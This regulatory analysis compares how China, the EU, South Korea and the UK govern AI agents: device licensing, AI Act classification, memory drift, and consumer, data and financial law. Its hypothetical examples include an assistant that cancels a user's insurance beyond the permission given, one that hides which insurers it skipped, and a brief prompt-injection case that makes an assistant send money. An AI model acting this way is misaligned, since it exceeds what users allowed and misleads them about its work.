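The People's Daily Online article places the upgrade before the review, which is slightly odd because the review must take place before formal service. Most likely, there is a limited rollout first, and general release follows once the experts have seen the results. If so, the ministry would get evidence from real use, which laboratory tests cannot supply. The Shanghai Securities News report adds that some manufacturers used to release upgrades before filing the paperwork. The new procedure is meant to end this practice.

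The procedure's effectiveness will depend on what counts as an upgrade. A new version of the phone's software clearly does. But much of an assistant's behaviour may depend on a model running on a remote server, which the provider can replace without sending anything to the phone. The words "and similar means" may be broad enough to cover such a replacement. They less easily cover changes to the agent's memory or new permissions that the user grants, though either can change what the assistant does on a phone that still matches its licence exactly.

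Two days before the notice appeared, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told a conference in Wuzhen that regulators could control an ordinary app by deciding whether a store may carry it. Agents, he said, keep learning and call on other agents, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. The upgrade procedure makes the phone maker clearly responsible for changes it makes itself, but responsibility is still hard to assign for changes that come from learning or from another company's agent.

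Review also takes time, which could delay urgent security fixes if they have no faster route. If researchers find a prompt injection that makes an assistant send money, the manufacturer should fix the weakness within hours or days. Neither Zhou nor National Business Daily mentions a faster route for such fixes.

### App developers can refuse

The notice also directs app stores to have developers declare, with an electronic signature, whether they agree to let agents call their apps. An agent may not call an app whose developer has not agreed.

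So the driver's permission is not enough. Suppose the driver asks the assistant to compare policies from five insurers, two of which have refused to let agents use their apps. The assistant can compare only three through apps, even though the driver could open all five by hand. If it doesn't mention the other two, the driver may believe it has found the cheapest policy on the market.

Developers have legitimate reasons to refuse. A bank may be unable to tell an authorised assistant from a thief, and an insurer may worry that customers will dispute terms they never read. But a large platform could also refuse in order to keep users inside its own app, or to favour its own agent over a competitor's. Although developers don't need a good reason to declare a refusal, the declaration makes it visible, which is better than an undeclared technical block.

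The word "call" could also cause disputes, because some agents request a result from an app through a programming interface, while others look at the screen and tap buttons as a person does. The rule's purpose suggests that it covers both, since an agent could otherwise avoid the need for consent by using the screen. A developer's declaration to an app store covers its app but not its website, so an assistant with a browser may still be able to buy the same policy from the insurer's website.

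App stores may not offer a version of an agent that is incompatible with the user's device. If an agent is non-compliant or unsafe, they must require a fix or remove it. These duties matter for downloaded agents, which never go through the licence test.

### The first approved phones

The ministry began licensing AI agent phones before it published the notice. It licensed the first, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, which carries the Doubao assistant, in late August 2026. On 29 September it licensed four more: three models in Honor's Magic 9 series and the STEPX Neo, from a subsidiary of the model developer StepFun (Yicai Global, *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access*, 2026).

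The three companies build their agents differently. Honor has added software for coordinating agents to its own operating system. STEPX designed its phone around a language model. Doubao is an assistant that operates other companies' apps directly. The ministry was evidently willing to license all three designs, so it has not required one architecture. But the rule on developers' consent may affect them unequally, because an assistant sold mainly on its ability to operate other companies' apps loses more when those companies refuse consent.

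All five approvals came before 6 November, so they are poor evidence of how the new requirements work. They do not show how many phones will fail the fraud tests or how long an upgrade review takes. The first major upgrades to these five models should provide better evidence.

Manufacturers have a strong incentive to get their products approved. Chinese smartphone shipments fell by 4.2% in the first half of 2026, to about 134 million, and Yicai Global notes that companies need to give people new reasons to replace their phones. Zhu Keli, founding director of a Chinese economic research institute, expects the rules to raise costs a little at first and to drive out poorly made products later. The rise in costs is very likely, but the effect on poor products depends on whether the tests can distinguish reliable agents from those that only perform well in a laboratory.

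### Identity codes for agents

The unique identity code is meant to let other systems recognise an agent. In the first half of 2026, China published seven national standards on connecting agents, covering the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, how agents describe themselves, how they find one another, how they interact and how they call tools. The Opinions propose exploring registration platforms, where others could look up an agent's developer, abilities and compliance certificates.

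A code would let the insurer in the example record which assistant bought the policy. If hundreds of customers complained about the same mistake, which might otherwise look like their own carelessness, the insurer could see that one agent had made all the purchases and trace that agent to a responsible company.

A code does not prove that the driver authorised this purchase. The insurer would need evidence that links the agent to the driver and shows that the driver permitted this type of policy at this price. A thief who takes over a properly registered assistant would still be using a genuine code. The code alone also does not show whether the agent chooses insurance well.

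The notice is also less strict about codes than about compatibility testing. Agents on the device should have a code "with reference to" the national standards, whereas the compatibility test must follow the relevant standards. This difference may leave manufacturers some freedom over the code's format. If each manufacturer chooses a different format, the codes will be much less useful to insurers and banks.

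### Payments and industry pacts

The most specific text on payments is a convention that China's payment association adopted in August 2026. It provides for filing before launch, "know-your-agent" checks and transaction limits. The checks are named after "know your customer", the practice of verifying who holds an account.

The transaction limits make the convention partly an action duty. A licence test happens before the driver buys the phone, but a payment company can apply a limit when an agent makes a purchase, whether the request comes from a preinstalled assistant, a downloaded one or a program on a remote server. A limit is a crude safeguard because it blocks large payments that the driver wanted and allows small unwanted ones. But it restricts the damage from any single mistake, including mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

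The convention is an industry agreement, so it binds the association's members and creates no public penalty. This is less of a weakness in payments than it would be elsewhere, because payment companies need a state licence and few would want to justify breaking their association's rules to their regulator. An agent developer is not bound merely because its users make payments, but it has to satisfy a payment company that is bound by the convention.

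An industry pact on agents followed in November 2026. The Opinions had encouraged associations and large companies to write such rules on subjects such as compliance, algorithms and fair competition. The pact binds only its signatories, and a driver who bought the wrong policy could not rely on the pact like a statute. The Opinions also propose a voluntary credit-rating scheme for agent companies, which might give such promises more weight if customers and app stores used the ratings.

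| Instrument | Legal force | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation Opinions, May 2026 | Policy guidelines with no penalties of their own | Guides regulators; companies only through other laws |
| Standards on connecting agents, first half of 2026 | National standards; the device notice refers to them for identity codes | Mainly makers of devices with preinstalled agents, through the notice |
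| Measures on human-like AI services, July 2026 | Binding rules | Providers of those services |
| Payment convention, August 2026 | Industry self-regulation | Members of the payment association |
| Device notice, November 2026 | Ministry notice, enforced through the network access licence | Device makers, with duties for agent developers and app stores |
| Industry pact, November 2026 | Voluntary agreement | Signatories |
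| Security standard for agent applications | In preparation; mandatory once in force | Not yet settled |

### What a cloud-based or self-installed agent escapes

The insurance errand has two more versions. In one, the driver downloads an assistant from an app store. In the other, the driver types the request into a website, and an agent on the provider's server does the rest in its own browser.

The downloaded assistant doesn't have to pass the licence test, because it was not on the phone when the ministry approved the phone. The fraud assessment before sale doesn't cover it, and the ministry's experts don't have to review each upgrade. The app store still checks its compatibility and can remove it, and it still needs other developers' consent before it opens their apps. If the driver installs it from outside any store, or on a laptop, the store's checks don't apply either.

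Fewer of the approval rules apply to the cloud agent, because it has no device to license, sends no upgrade to a phone, and can use insurers' websites without opening their apps. The same is true of an agent that a company runs on its own servers to process claims. The Cyberspace Administration clearly had such products in mind, since its explanation of the Opinions names cloud-based agents alongside phone assistants. But the Opinions offer self-assessment and platform management for low-risk uses, and depend on measures from sector regulators for sensitive ones.

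Both agents are still subject to data protection and contract law, and to the rules on generative AI services if they serve the mainland public. A payment company may also block the purchase. But no authority checks the finished agent, with its tools and permissions, before the driver uses it.

Starting with preinstalled agents makes sense because they can have deep access to a phone's functions, they reach people who never chose to install one, and the ministry could attach the checks to an existing licence. But how a company delivers its agent is a weak guide to the harm the agent can do. A cloud agent with a user's passwords could do more damage than a preinstalled assistant that can only read messages. A phone maker could also ship a phone without an agent and invite the buyer to download one on the first day. The app store's duties would still apply, but the ministry would not have tested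 the phone and agent together.

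## How do the EU and South Korea regulate an agent as a product?

The EU and South Korea regulate AI mainly according to its use, and neither has an approval scheme specifically for agents. An agent that ranks job applicants is subject to heavy requirements in both places, while one that summarises meetings is subject to few. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU will require providers of high-risk systems to assess them before sale and again after certain changes. South Korea's lighter requirements have applied since January 2026, although the responsible ministry is mostly refraining from fines. The phone assistant that renews car insurance would probably avoid the heavier requirements in South Korea, but in the EU that depends partly on how the phone maker advertises it.

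### How the AI Act covers agents without naming them

The AI Act never mentions agents as a category. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues find that an agent meets every part of this definition. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks before each step and one that never asks. Memory is a form of adaptation, and making a payment or deleting a file influences an environment.

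In its published answer on agents, the European Commission also says that the AI Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, so the rules for both apply to them. The answer doesn't explain how to apply those rules to an agent whose behaviour changes in use, but the Commission has invited bids for technical work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

Some rules apply to an agent whatever its purpose. Article 5 bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission thinks complying may require safeguards in an agent's design. An assistant that pressured a confused elderly user into a ruinous contract could fall under this ban, but one that merely chose a poor insurance policy would not.

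Two more bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider, including one whose agent has an image-editing tool, can breach them without intending such use if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate.

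Article 50 adds transparency duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers must design AI systems so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks on generated content. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent may also deal with people who never chose to use it, such as the recipient of an email it sends. If the insurance assistant chats with a human employee at an insurer, the employee should know that an AI is writing the messages, but this notice does not restrict what the assistant may buy.

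### Classification by intended purpose

The main product duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent can enter this class under Article 6(1) if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself such a product, for example a medical device. The product must also need an outside safety assessment. Alternatively, an agent can enter it under Article 6(2) if its intended purpose is one of the uses in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas:

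- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within each area count. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explain how the Commission would apply this test. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

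In recruitment, the European Commission's draft classifies a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision, because the ranking influences who gets the job. Adding an approval checkpoint may therefore make a recruitment agent safer, but it does not by itself move the agent out of the high-risk class. A tool that only schedules interviews can use an exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but no system that profiles people can use it. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting an agent into modules that each look harmless. If the modules together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission would classify them as one system, and the draft applies this specifically to agentic systems.

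Buying car insurance is not a high-risk use under Annex III. The annex covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but that concerns an insurer's decisions about its customers. The phone's approval doesn't make the assistant high-risk either. Under the 2026 amendments, a product does not trigger Article 6(1) if it needs an outside assessment solely because of risks such as radio interference. China extended its phone licence to cover preinstalled agents, but the EU has largely ruled out a similar approach.

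The phone maker's marketing could still subject its assistant to the high-risk requirements. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would be part of the system's intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements suggest otherwise. A phone maker whose advertisement shows the assistant sorting job applications might therefore have to meet the requirements. This would stop providers from avoiding the rules through small print, but it could also subject many assistants that people use mainly for errands to the same requirements.

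Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a related problem for companies that buy a general-purpose assistant. HR staff might use the assistant to summarise CVs and then start using it to compare candidates. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether informal use like this counts as such a change, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. The paper was published by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the project.

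### Nine kinds of agent

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories by the work they do and the systems they connect to. The table gives their main results under the AI Act. Most of these agents handle personal data, so data protection law also applies to them.

| Agent | Typical actions | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, issues refunds | Transparency; high-risk if part of certain credit or insurance decisions |
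| HR and recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates | High-risk |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Transparency |
| Finance and accounting | Checks invoices, triggers payments | High-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness |
| Sales and marketing | Contacts customers, writes posts | Transparency, including marks on generated content |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Transparency; more if it feeds high-risk decisions |
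| IT operations | Restarts and repairs systems | High-risk if it manages critical infrastructure |
| Healthcare | Suggests diagnoses, manages appointments | High-risk as a medical device |
| Personal assistant | Handles email, books travel | Transparency |

The healthcare entry is too broad if it means every agent in a hospital. As the paper notes elsewhere, the agent's purpose must meet the legal definition of a medical device, and an agent that only books appointments would not normally do so. The entry for personal assistants may be out of date, because the paper appeared in April, a month before the Commission's draft. An assistant advertised for every purpose may now be harder to keep out of the high-risk class. Nannini and colleagues say that providers of general-purpose agent platforms can either exclude high-risk uses in both the contract and the software or design for the foreseeable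 use with the strictest requirements.

An agent outside the high-risk class faces few safety checks before sale. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the EU's General Product Safety Regulation probably does not cover software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act covers such software but regulates only its cybersecurity. A downloaded assistant that resists hackers but routinely buys its user unsuitable insurance might therefore meet every product requirement that applies to it.

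### What a high-risk provider must do before sale

Suppose that a vendor wants to sell retailers an agent that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 9 will require a risk management process that continues for as long as the agent is in use. The vendor must:

1. identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
2. estimate those risks under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse
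3. take measures to reduce them
4. test the agent against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance

An agent's tools add risks beyond discrimination. If the agent can send email, it might reject an applicant before a recruiter has seen the application. The vendor could tell the model never to send rejections, but Nannini and colleagues argue that such an instruction is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. The vendor should instead leave the sending function out of the agent's tools.

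Other articles set requirements for data quality, accuracy, cybersecurity, logging and, under Article 14, human oversight. The vendor also needs a quality management system and technical documentation detailed enough for an authority to check compliance. The documentation must describe any changes to the agent that the vendor has planned in advance, which matters if the agent has a memory. Smaller companies may use a simplified form of the documentation.

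The vendor then carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the agent meets these requirements. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor, so the vendor of a recruitment agent does the check itself. After the assessment, the vendor signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the agent in an EU database. National authorities can inspect the documents later, but unlike China's industry ministry with phones, they don't approve each agent before sale.

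European technical standards should make this easier, since a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. In April the main standards were still being prepared, and were planned to be finished in the last quarter of 2026. Nannini and colleagues cite a forecast by The Future Society, a policy organisation, that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". That forecast concerns unfinished drafts, but it gives vendors a reason not to rely on standards alone.

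### The new dates

Under the original AI Act, duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation adopted on 8 July, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It attributes the delay to late standards and unprepared national authorities. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original Annex III deadline.

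Until December 2027, the vendor can sell its recruitment agent without a conformity assessment under the Act. If it has lawfully sold at least one unit by then, it can keep selling the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, all the high-risk duties apply.

This gives vendors a reason to launch early, but the advantage may not last long for agents, because their providers regularly replace models and add tools. According to the draft guidelines, providers and deployers must bring systems intended for public authorities into compliance by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

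### When a recruitment agent changes after sale

A conformity assessment covers the agent that the vendor examined. Article 3(23) determines when a later change makes a new assessment necessary. A change after sale is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it also does one of two things:

- affects compliance with the high-risk requirements
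- alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system

Suppose a retailer buys the recruitment agent to read CVs and rank applicants against a list of skills. Later, the retailer adds a tool that analyses applicants' videos and recommends whom to interview. The vendor's assessment did not cover video, and the tool could introduce new errors, such as lower scores for applicants with a speech impairment. The agent almost certainly needs a new assessment, because the change was unplanned and affects whether the agent meets the requirements on accuracy and bias. Schnurr reaches a similar conclusion about a retailer that adds video analysis and also starts to assess existing staff for promotion.

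Because the retailer made the change, it becomes the provider of the modified agent. The vendor must give the retailer documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing. According to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, the retailer does not have to repeat tests on parts that the video tool does not affect. If the vendor had added the tool, the vendor would have had to do the new assessment.

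Not every new tool has this effect. A calendar tool that only books interview slots is unlikely to affect the rankings, so the agent could probably keep its existing assessment. The vendor or retailer would still need to check what else the connection lets the agent read or change.

The agent's memory is harder to deal with. Suppose that in April it starts saving notes about which recommended applicants the managers invite to interview. The managers often pass over people with gaps in their employment. By September the agent ranks such applicants lower, although nobody has installed an update or rewritten an instruction. This could disadvantage parents returning to work.

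Whether this needs a new assessment depends largely on what the vendor planned. Under Article 43(4), when a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. If the vendor had tested how memory affects rankings and set limits on the effect, a shift within those limits would need no new assessment. Schnurr notes that a change beyond the limits could create new risks, so the safer reading is that it would need a new assessment.

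If the vendor never considered memory, the law is less clear. The shift was unplanned and affects compliance, which fits the wording of Article 3(23), but it happened gradually, so the modification has no obvious date. It is also unclear who made it, because the vendor built the memory and the retailer's managers supplied the choices that filled it. Article 25 makes a company the new provider when it "makes" a substantial modification, and the retailer may not have made one if its managers were only doing their jobs.

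Nannini and colleagues distinguish between three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change:

- **Planned adaptation**, such as choosing from a documented set of tools, is not a substantial modification if the provider assessed it.
- **Further training**, which alters the model itself, may be one if the provider did not plan and test it.
- **Emergent drift**, such as a gradual change caused by memory kept between sessions, is the hardest to classify.

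They trace the difficulty to the origins of EU product law, which treats a modification as an event, such as a software update, after which someone supplies the product again. But memory can change an agent a little with every use, without anyone supplying it again.

The paper concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act, because a provider who can't detect such a change can't show that the agent still meets the requirements. The argument is strong, but "currently" is out of date because the Omnibus has postponed the requirements. The conclusion also applies only to drift that the provider cannot trace. A vendor could switch off memory between sessions, or keep dated copies of the agent's tools, instructions and memory, then run the same 500 test applications every month and compare the rankings with those from the original assessment. This would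 not catch every change, but it would probably reveal a growing penalty for employment gaps if enough of the test applications included such gaps.

It is also unclear whether some more ordinary changes count as substantial modifications. Schnurr's examples are a customer lowering the shortlist threshold using the vendor's own settings and a vendor replacing the underlying model with a newer one. Both can change who gets an interview. A vendor can avoid some repeat assessments by planning for many changes at the start, but it then needs evidence that the agent remains compliant across all of them. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

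An update to one system can also affect another that nobody has modified. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the score to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. A planned update improves the risk scores for elderly patients but changes what a given score means, so the alarm may become less reliable. The update is probably not a substantial modification of the scoring system, and the alarm system itself is unchanged. Agents that rely on other agents' results could have the same problem.

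### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the Act's duties into three groups: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and wider governance duties for high-impact systems. Like the EU's law, the Act defines AI systems broadly enough to include agents but has no separate category for them.

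Article 2 defines high-impact AI as systems that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields. These include energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, the evaluation of school pupils, and decisions such as hiring and loan screening. An agent that ranks job applicants therefore falls into a listed field. A phone assistant that buys car insurance for its user probably does not, although the user would still have to be told in advance that it runs on generative AI.

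The duties fall on "AI business operators", which ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes as any entity engaged in business related to the AI industry. The vendor of the recruitment agent clearly qualifies. A retailer that uses the agent only to fill its own vacancies may be just a customer, in which case the duties would stay with the vendor. The ministry's guidelines help interpret the Act but are not legally binding.

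Under Article 33, an operator must check in advance whether its AI is high-impact, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. Article 34 then requires the operator to:

- prepare and carry out a risk management plan
- explain the system's results and main criteria, as far as technically possible
- protect users
- have people supervise the system
- keep documents that show what it did to ensure safety

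South Korea's Act is less strict than the EU's rules about checks before sale. Operators need only make an effort to assess a high-impact system's effects on basic rights and to obtain certification. The vendor's risk management plan should cover the possibility that the agent's memory gradually changes its rankings. But without a compulsory assessment like the EU's, there may be no tested version to compare with the agent's later behaviour.

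South Korea's penalties are also much smaller, with a maximum administrative fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), while the EU AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists failing to appoint a domestic representative, violating a corrective order and refusing an inspection among the grounds for a fine. A poor risk management plan is therefore more likely to lead to an order to improve it, with a fine only if the operator disobeys.

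The Ministry of Science and ICT has also postponed most enforcement. Its November 2025 announcement, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, promised a grace period of at least one year on fines. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that the ministry is generally deferring investigations as well, except for serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Under this exception, the ministry might investigate a recruitment agent that systematically excluded disabled applicants, but probably not one that ranked people carelessly.

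IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* criticises this approach and quotes ministry documents describing an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The criticism is fair about fines, but South Korea's duties are already law, and a customer can ask a vendor for its risk management plan now. The EU's equivalent duties are still a year away.

The ministry has issued guidelines on identifying high-impact AI, operators' duties, impact assessments, transparency for generative AI, and the safety of advanced AI. None of these subjects is specific to agents, so an operator must work out whether adding a tool or a memory turns an ordinary assistant into high-impact AI, or ask the ministry to decide.

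## How do the UK and Singapore make deployers answer for what agents do?

The UK and Singapore hold companies responsible for their agents mainly through laws that predate the agents. If a British retailer's agent wrongly refuses refunds, the retailer breaks the same consumer law as if its staff had refused them, and the regulator can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Singapore has published more detailed advice on limiting an agent before it starts work, but a company can ignore that advice without penalty as long as it breaks no law. Neither country has an approval scheme for agents like the one China has for phones, so most of these duties apply whether or not the agent has changed since launch. The drawback is that regulators usually step in only after something has gone wrong.

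### The same consumer law for staff and software

The most direct British text on deployers is *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which the CMA published on 9 March 2026. Its main principle is that a business is responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. The guidance is not legally binding, but RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* treats it as a useful indication of what the CMA will expect when it enforces the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

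Suppose an online shoe shop gives customers 60 days to return unworn shoes. Its agent applies only the 14-day cancellation period that the law guarantees for most online purchases, and refuses a customer on day 40. The shop has broken its own terms and misinformed the customer, even though no employee saw the request. The shop may be able to recover its losses from the company that built the agent, but Chan (2026) points out in *When AI Acts* that a contract with a supplier does not remove the shop's liability to regulators.

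An agent that misreads the returns policy could give thousands of people the same wrong answer in a weekend, while an employee might turn away only a few customers before a colleague notices. The CMA therefore wants businesses to fix problems especially quickly when an agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers. Rewriting an instruction may be enough to correct the agent, but the shop would still owe refunds to the people it had already turned away.

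The CMA's guidance restates the law that a business must answer questions about prices and rights accurately and must not make it difficult for customers to use those rights. It also advises businesses to test an agent before launch and to have someone with appropriate experience review its work. A business that skips the tests has probably broken no consumer law if its agent treats everyone properly. If the agent misleads people, the missing tests will make the business much harder to defend.

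In one of the CMA's four worked examples, which is close to the insurance errand, a deal-comparison service uses an agent to ask customers for their preferences and recommend the cheapest match. The service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranked the results and any links it has with suppliers. In the Chinese example, two of five insurers refused to let the assistant use their apps. A British comparison service in that position should tell the driver that it compared only three.

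An agent can disclose a policy's exclusions and still recommend an unsuitable policy. The CMA expects results to match the customer's search criteria, so an agent would clearly fail if it recommended a policy that excludes commuting after the driver had mentioned a commute. The case is harder if the agent never asked about commuting, because the policy would match everything the driver had said and the service could argue that it had displayed the exclusion clearly.

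Consumer law also covers only how a business treats consumers, so it has little bearing on an agent that deletes its own company's records or negotiates badly with a wholesaler.

The CMA is using its new powers. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) counts 20 investigations in the regime's first 18 months. Since April 2026 the CMA has settled seven cases, imposed fines totalling more than £11.8 million and ordered redress totalling more than £2.3 million. These totals are small compared with the maximum fine, which would be £100 million for a single company with a turnover of £1 billion, but they give retailers good reason to follow non-binding guidance.

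### A personal agent reaches the UK

The March guidance is mainly for businesses whose agents deal with customers, whereas a personal agent works for the customer. On 24 November 2026 Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK, and the same day the CMA (2026) published a statement on what consumer law requires of companies that supply such agents.

A supplier must accurately describe how the agent works and warn people about its risks and limitations when they sign up. People using the agent need to know what could follow from giving it more access to their information or more freedom to act, and they must be able to change these settings easily. The terms and conditions must be fair, match the advertising and contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong.

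These duties affect runtime autonomy directly, because users choose much of it through settings. Suppose a user turns on an assistant's "manage my household bills" setting expecting reminders, and the assistant cancels their car insurance to switch to a cheaper policy. The supplier may be able to show that the user gave permission, but it could still have misled them if neither the label nor the explanation made clear that the assistant would cancel contracts by itself.

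The CMA did not have to approve Muse before the launch. Meta told the regulator about its plans several weeks earlier and, after discussions, changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA's statement does not specify which terms changed, so outsiders cannot judge how much the talks achieved. The talks are continuing, and the CMA intends to review how Muse works in practice. This kind of informal supervision can correct a problem before the first customer signs up, which a fine cannot do. But it works best with large companies that come forward, and a small developer could launch a similar agent without telling anyone.

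The CMA and the ICO also advise users to look for the settings that control when an agent needs approval, start with the most limited mode, and check whether a permission covers one task or continues afterwards. This is sensible, but it depends on suppliers offering settings that people can understand.

None of this fully settles who pays when a personal agent buys the wrong thing. Even if Meta describes Muse accurately and an insurer displays its exclusions properly, the driver could still end up with a policy that does not cover the commute. British customers can usually cancel new car insurance within 14 days, but that helps only if the driver reads the policy, which is one of the tasks the agent was supposed to take over.

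### Who is responsible for personal data

Data protection law applies to many of the same actions, because an agent that deals with people nearly always handles personal data. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties.

In January 2026 the ICO published a report on agents, which Chan summarises. Organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems, but it can be hard to tell which organisation is the controller. A travel company's booking agent might use one company's model, another's scaffolding and a third company's hotel search tool. The travel company is clearly a controller for the bookings. The search company may be only a processor while it looks up rooms. If it also keeps travellers' searches to improve its own advertising,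 it becomes a controller for that use because it has chosen the purpose itself.

Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, tells ordinary businesses that responsibility lies mostly with them rather than with the builder. That is a good working assumption for a firm that sets up an agent to email customers, but it is less reliable when several suppliers contribute and some use the data for their own purposes.

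The law also requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes. This is awkward for agents, whose appeal is that they can take on open-ended tasks, and the ICO is concerned that companies will define their purposes too broadly. "Helping customers" would cover almost anything the travel company's agent might do. "Booking and changing the trips a customer requests" is narrower and would not justify reading old emails to estimate how much the customer could afford next year.

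An agent may also infer sensitive facts that nobody gave it. For example, a request for hotels near a dialysis clinic suggests a health condition, and health data has extra legal protection. The ICO is also concerned that personal assistants bring email, calendars and finances together, so a single security failure could expose all of them.

Serious breaches of UK data protection law can cost a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

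The ICO is still working out how to apply the law in detail. Its call for evidence, which closed on 20 November 2026, covered six themes, including security, logging and who counts as a controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO also made more specific requests about keeping users' sessions separate, logs that reveal tampering and six-part identifiers for agents (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*).

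Separate sessions matter because an AI travel agent must not use one customer's passport number in another customer's booking. A deployer whose agent leaks the number this way has probably broken existing security duties. Lacking a six-part identifier does not in itself break any rule, because the ICO was asking for evidence, not setting a standard.

The answers will feed into the planned statutory code on AI and automated decision-making. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, courts must take a statutory code into account where it is relevant, although failing to follow the code does not by itself make a company liable. The code could therefore turn a general duty, such as keeping data secure, into something a deployer can check its agent against.

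### Agents that move money

Financial regulation is stricter than consumer law in that some activities need permission in advance. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published the day Muse launched, is addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require authorisation. A company cannot avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider. Parliament, not the FCA, decides which activities require authorisation.

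Authorisation depends on what the agent does, so a change after launch can make authorisation necessary. An assistant that explains how mortgages work probably needs no authorisation. If its supplier later lets it recommend a particular mortgage and submit the application, the supplier may need authorisation before it offers the new function. Under the EU's test for a substantial modification, it matters whether the provider planned the change in its original assessment, but that makes no difference here. The FCA intends to keep assessing services that companies deliver through agents as those services change.

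A firm that carries on a regulated activity without authorisation commits a criminal offence and may be unable to enforce the resulting contracts against its customers.

Authorised firms and their senior managers stay responsible for agents they buy from someone else. Albu reports that the FCA expects them to understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates and how to control it in real time, including under stress. The FCA also points to its Consumer Duty, binding rules that require firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. A bank that lets an agent arrange loans without checking for obvious signs of financial distress could break those rules even if the agent followed its instructions exactly.

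Firms must also prepare for agents that their customers send. An insurer that receives an application from a driver's AI assistant needs to know that it is dealing with an agent, what the driver has consented to and what the agent may agree to. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept agents' payment instructions at all, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. A bank could reasonably refuse until it knows who bears the loss from a mistake. But if most banks refuse, some users may give their agents their passwords, which would make it harder for banks to tell an agent from its owner.

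### What the joint statement adds

If Muse bought car insurance for a driver, the CMA would look at what Meta had told the driver, the ICO at where the driver's claims history went, and the FCA at whether Meta had permission to arrange insurance. Ofcom, the fourth member of the DRCF, enforces online safety law.

The joint statement of 30 October 2026 by the four DRCF regulators is meant to make this overlap easier to follow. In it, they explain how existing law applies, what work they already have under way, and how they will cooperate as more people use personal agents. The statement, including its plans for cooperation, creates no new duties for deployers. Their existing duties come from the underlying statutes, and the regulator responsible for the relevant statute would bring any case.

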